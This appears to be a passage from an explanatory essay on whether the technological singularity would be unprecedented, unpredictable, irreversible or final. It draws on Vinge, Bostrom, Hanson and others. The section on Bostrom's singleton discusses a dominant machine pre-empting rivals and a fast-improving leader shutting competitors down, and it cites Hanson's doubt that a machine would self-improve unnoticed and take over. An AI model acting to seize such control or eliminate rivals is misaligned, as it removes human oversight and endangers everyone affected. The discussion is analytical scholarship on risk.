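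This limit is only partial. A chess player facing a champion cannot predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could would play as well, but can predict that the champion will win. People might likewise foresee some results of a stronger mind's actions without foreseeing how it would achieve them. They would have to know its aims, however, and Vinge doubted that anyone could build in rules strict enough to be safe without making the machine clearly less able.

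### Bostrom's singleton

Even a transition that nobody could foresee might be followed by others, so it would be the last only if something prevented them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one such mechanism, the singleton, in his 2006 essay *What Is a Singleton?* A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its territory. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant machine could each be a singleton.

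A singleton could pre-empt rivals by choice, looking for possible ones and stopping them before they became a threat. The microbes that live on light kept newcomers out only because they were already better at using it. A singleton could also decide to allow further transitions, or carry them out itself.

Whether advanced AI would lead to a singleton depends partly on the speed of progress. Suppose that the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and that both double their capability at the same steady pace. If doubling takes two years, the leader is about 19 percent ahead. If it takes one month, the leader is 64 times as capable, which might be enough to shut the rival down.

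Hanson, by contrast, argues in his IEEE Spectrum essay that most gains from innovation come from large numbers of builders and users who each improve something small, so no single project should leave everyone else behind. He thinks it unlikely that one machine will soon run through a whole series of improvements unnoticed in a week and then take over the world. Bostrom's mechanism would be less likely to operate if growth were very fast everywhere than if one place advanced suddenly.

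To prevent further transitions, a singleton would also have to last, because other powers could arise and new transitions could begin if it collapsed. If it had a constant 1 percent chance of collapsing each century, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to have control over threats, but a singleton that meets this definition could still lose that control later.

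### Four different properties

Writers who call the singularity unique may mean that it is unprecedented, unpredictable, irreversible or final. None of these properties implies another, as four ordinary events show.

| Property | Meaning | An event with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented | No earlier event of the kind | The first Moon landing |
| Unpredictable | People could not have foreseen it | The stock-market crash of October 1987 |
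| Irreversible | People cannot restore the earlier state | Burning a tonne of coal |
| Final | No later event of the kind follows | Sweden's change to driving on the right, if Swedes never change again |

American engineers had planned the first Moon landing for years before it happened in July 1969, and five more landings followed before people stopped going. The 1987 stock market crash surprised investors, although markets had crashed before. Prices recovered within two years, and other crashes came later. Burning coal is routine and predictable, and people still do it, but nobody can turn the smoke and ash back into coal. Sweden's government announced the country's switch to driving on the right years before it took effect in 1967. Other countries had already switched, and Swedes could switch back if they were willing to pay for new signs and junctions.

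Transitions combine these properties in different ways. Farming became almost impossible to reverse once it fed far more people than hunting could, but it was not final, because industry followed. Vinge described a possible future with the opposite combination. If computer hardware stopped improving before anyone built a superhuman mind, he expected people to remember the period as a golden age and the end of progress. An ordinary transition would then have been the last great one, without anyone recognizing it at the time.

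The economist Wim Naudé argues that the last transition was the Industrial Revolution, which began humanity's final phase. He estimates that growth will reach the limits set by thermodynamics in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after the invention of artificial superintelligence. On his account, the Industrial Revolution would be final because nobody would survive to make another transition. His argument doesn't require a singleton or a mind that people cannot understand.

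The famous arguments each establish at most one or two of the properties. Vinge argues that the singularity would be unpredictable, and Good argues that it would be unprecedented. Kurzweil's definition includes irreversible change. Only extinction or something like Bostrom's singleton would also make the singularity final.

### "It has happened before, so it will happen again"

The hunting economy gave way to farming, and farming gave way to industry. If each growth mode has a fixed chance q of leading to a faster one, the probability of both transitions is q², which is 0.81 if q is 0.9 and 0.25 if q is 0.5. The record therefore favours the higher value by only about three to one.

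Even this is probably too generous, because of the same kind of selection effect that complicates the evidence from human evolution. Only a world where both shifts succeeded would have economists to count them, so the count alone gives almost no reason to expect a third.

Coefficient Giving defends the weaker conclusion that people should give some probability to growth accelerating again, because it has become much faster over the course of history and nobody has a reliable explanation of why. This seems reasonable as long as it isn't used to predict when the acceleration will happen. In his analysis for Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, David Roodman points out that growth has slowed before and that each slowdown ended in a burst of innovation. He allows that the present slowdown could be different.

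If Hanson is right, the series cannot go on for long, and the next singularity could be one of the last. He considered a new mode in which the economy doubles every two years, which is very slow by the standard of his projections. Even at that rate, the economy would grow about a millionfold in forty years. He thought growth would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

### "Nothing like it has happened, so history is no guide"

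Even if an event is new as a whole, history may still help explain its parts. Hanson, for example, uses two familiar effects of machines on wages to reason about a labour market that has never existed. When machines began to assemble cars in the 1920s, the pay of stable hands and saddle makers fell because cars replaced horses, while the pay of machinists and car designers rose because their work had become more valuable. He argues that the second effect has usually been larger so far, but that it would stop protecting workers if machines could suddenly do a wide range of human jobs.

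In 2005 Vinge also considered comparing the singularity to printing, farming, fire and the beginning of life, but he still thought the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest match. That comparison gives some guidance about what a singularity could mean for humans. Chimpanzees could not have foreseen cities, but their prospects came to depend on what humans wanted, and humans did not have to hate them to destroy their forests.

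The next transition would also differ from those to farming and industry because people already expect it. The first farmers were not trying to start or stop a new growth mode. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that the expectation of a technological singularity can itself change how societies behave, well before any machine reaches the threshold. Governments and companies may race to be first, or they may restrict the research and prevent the singularity. If they prevent it, forecasts that extend Hanson's series and forecasts that rely on Good's argument would both be wrong.
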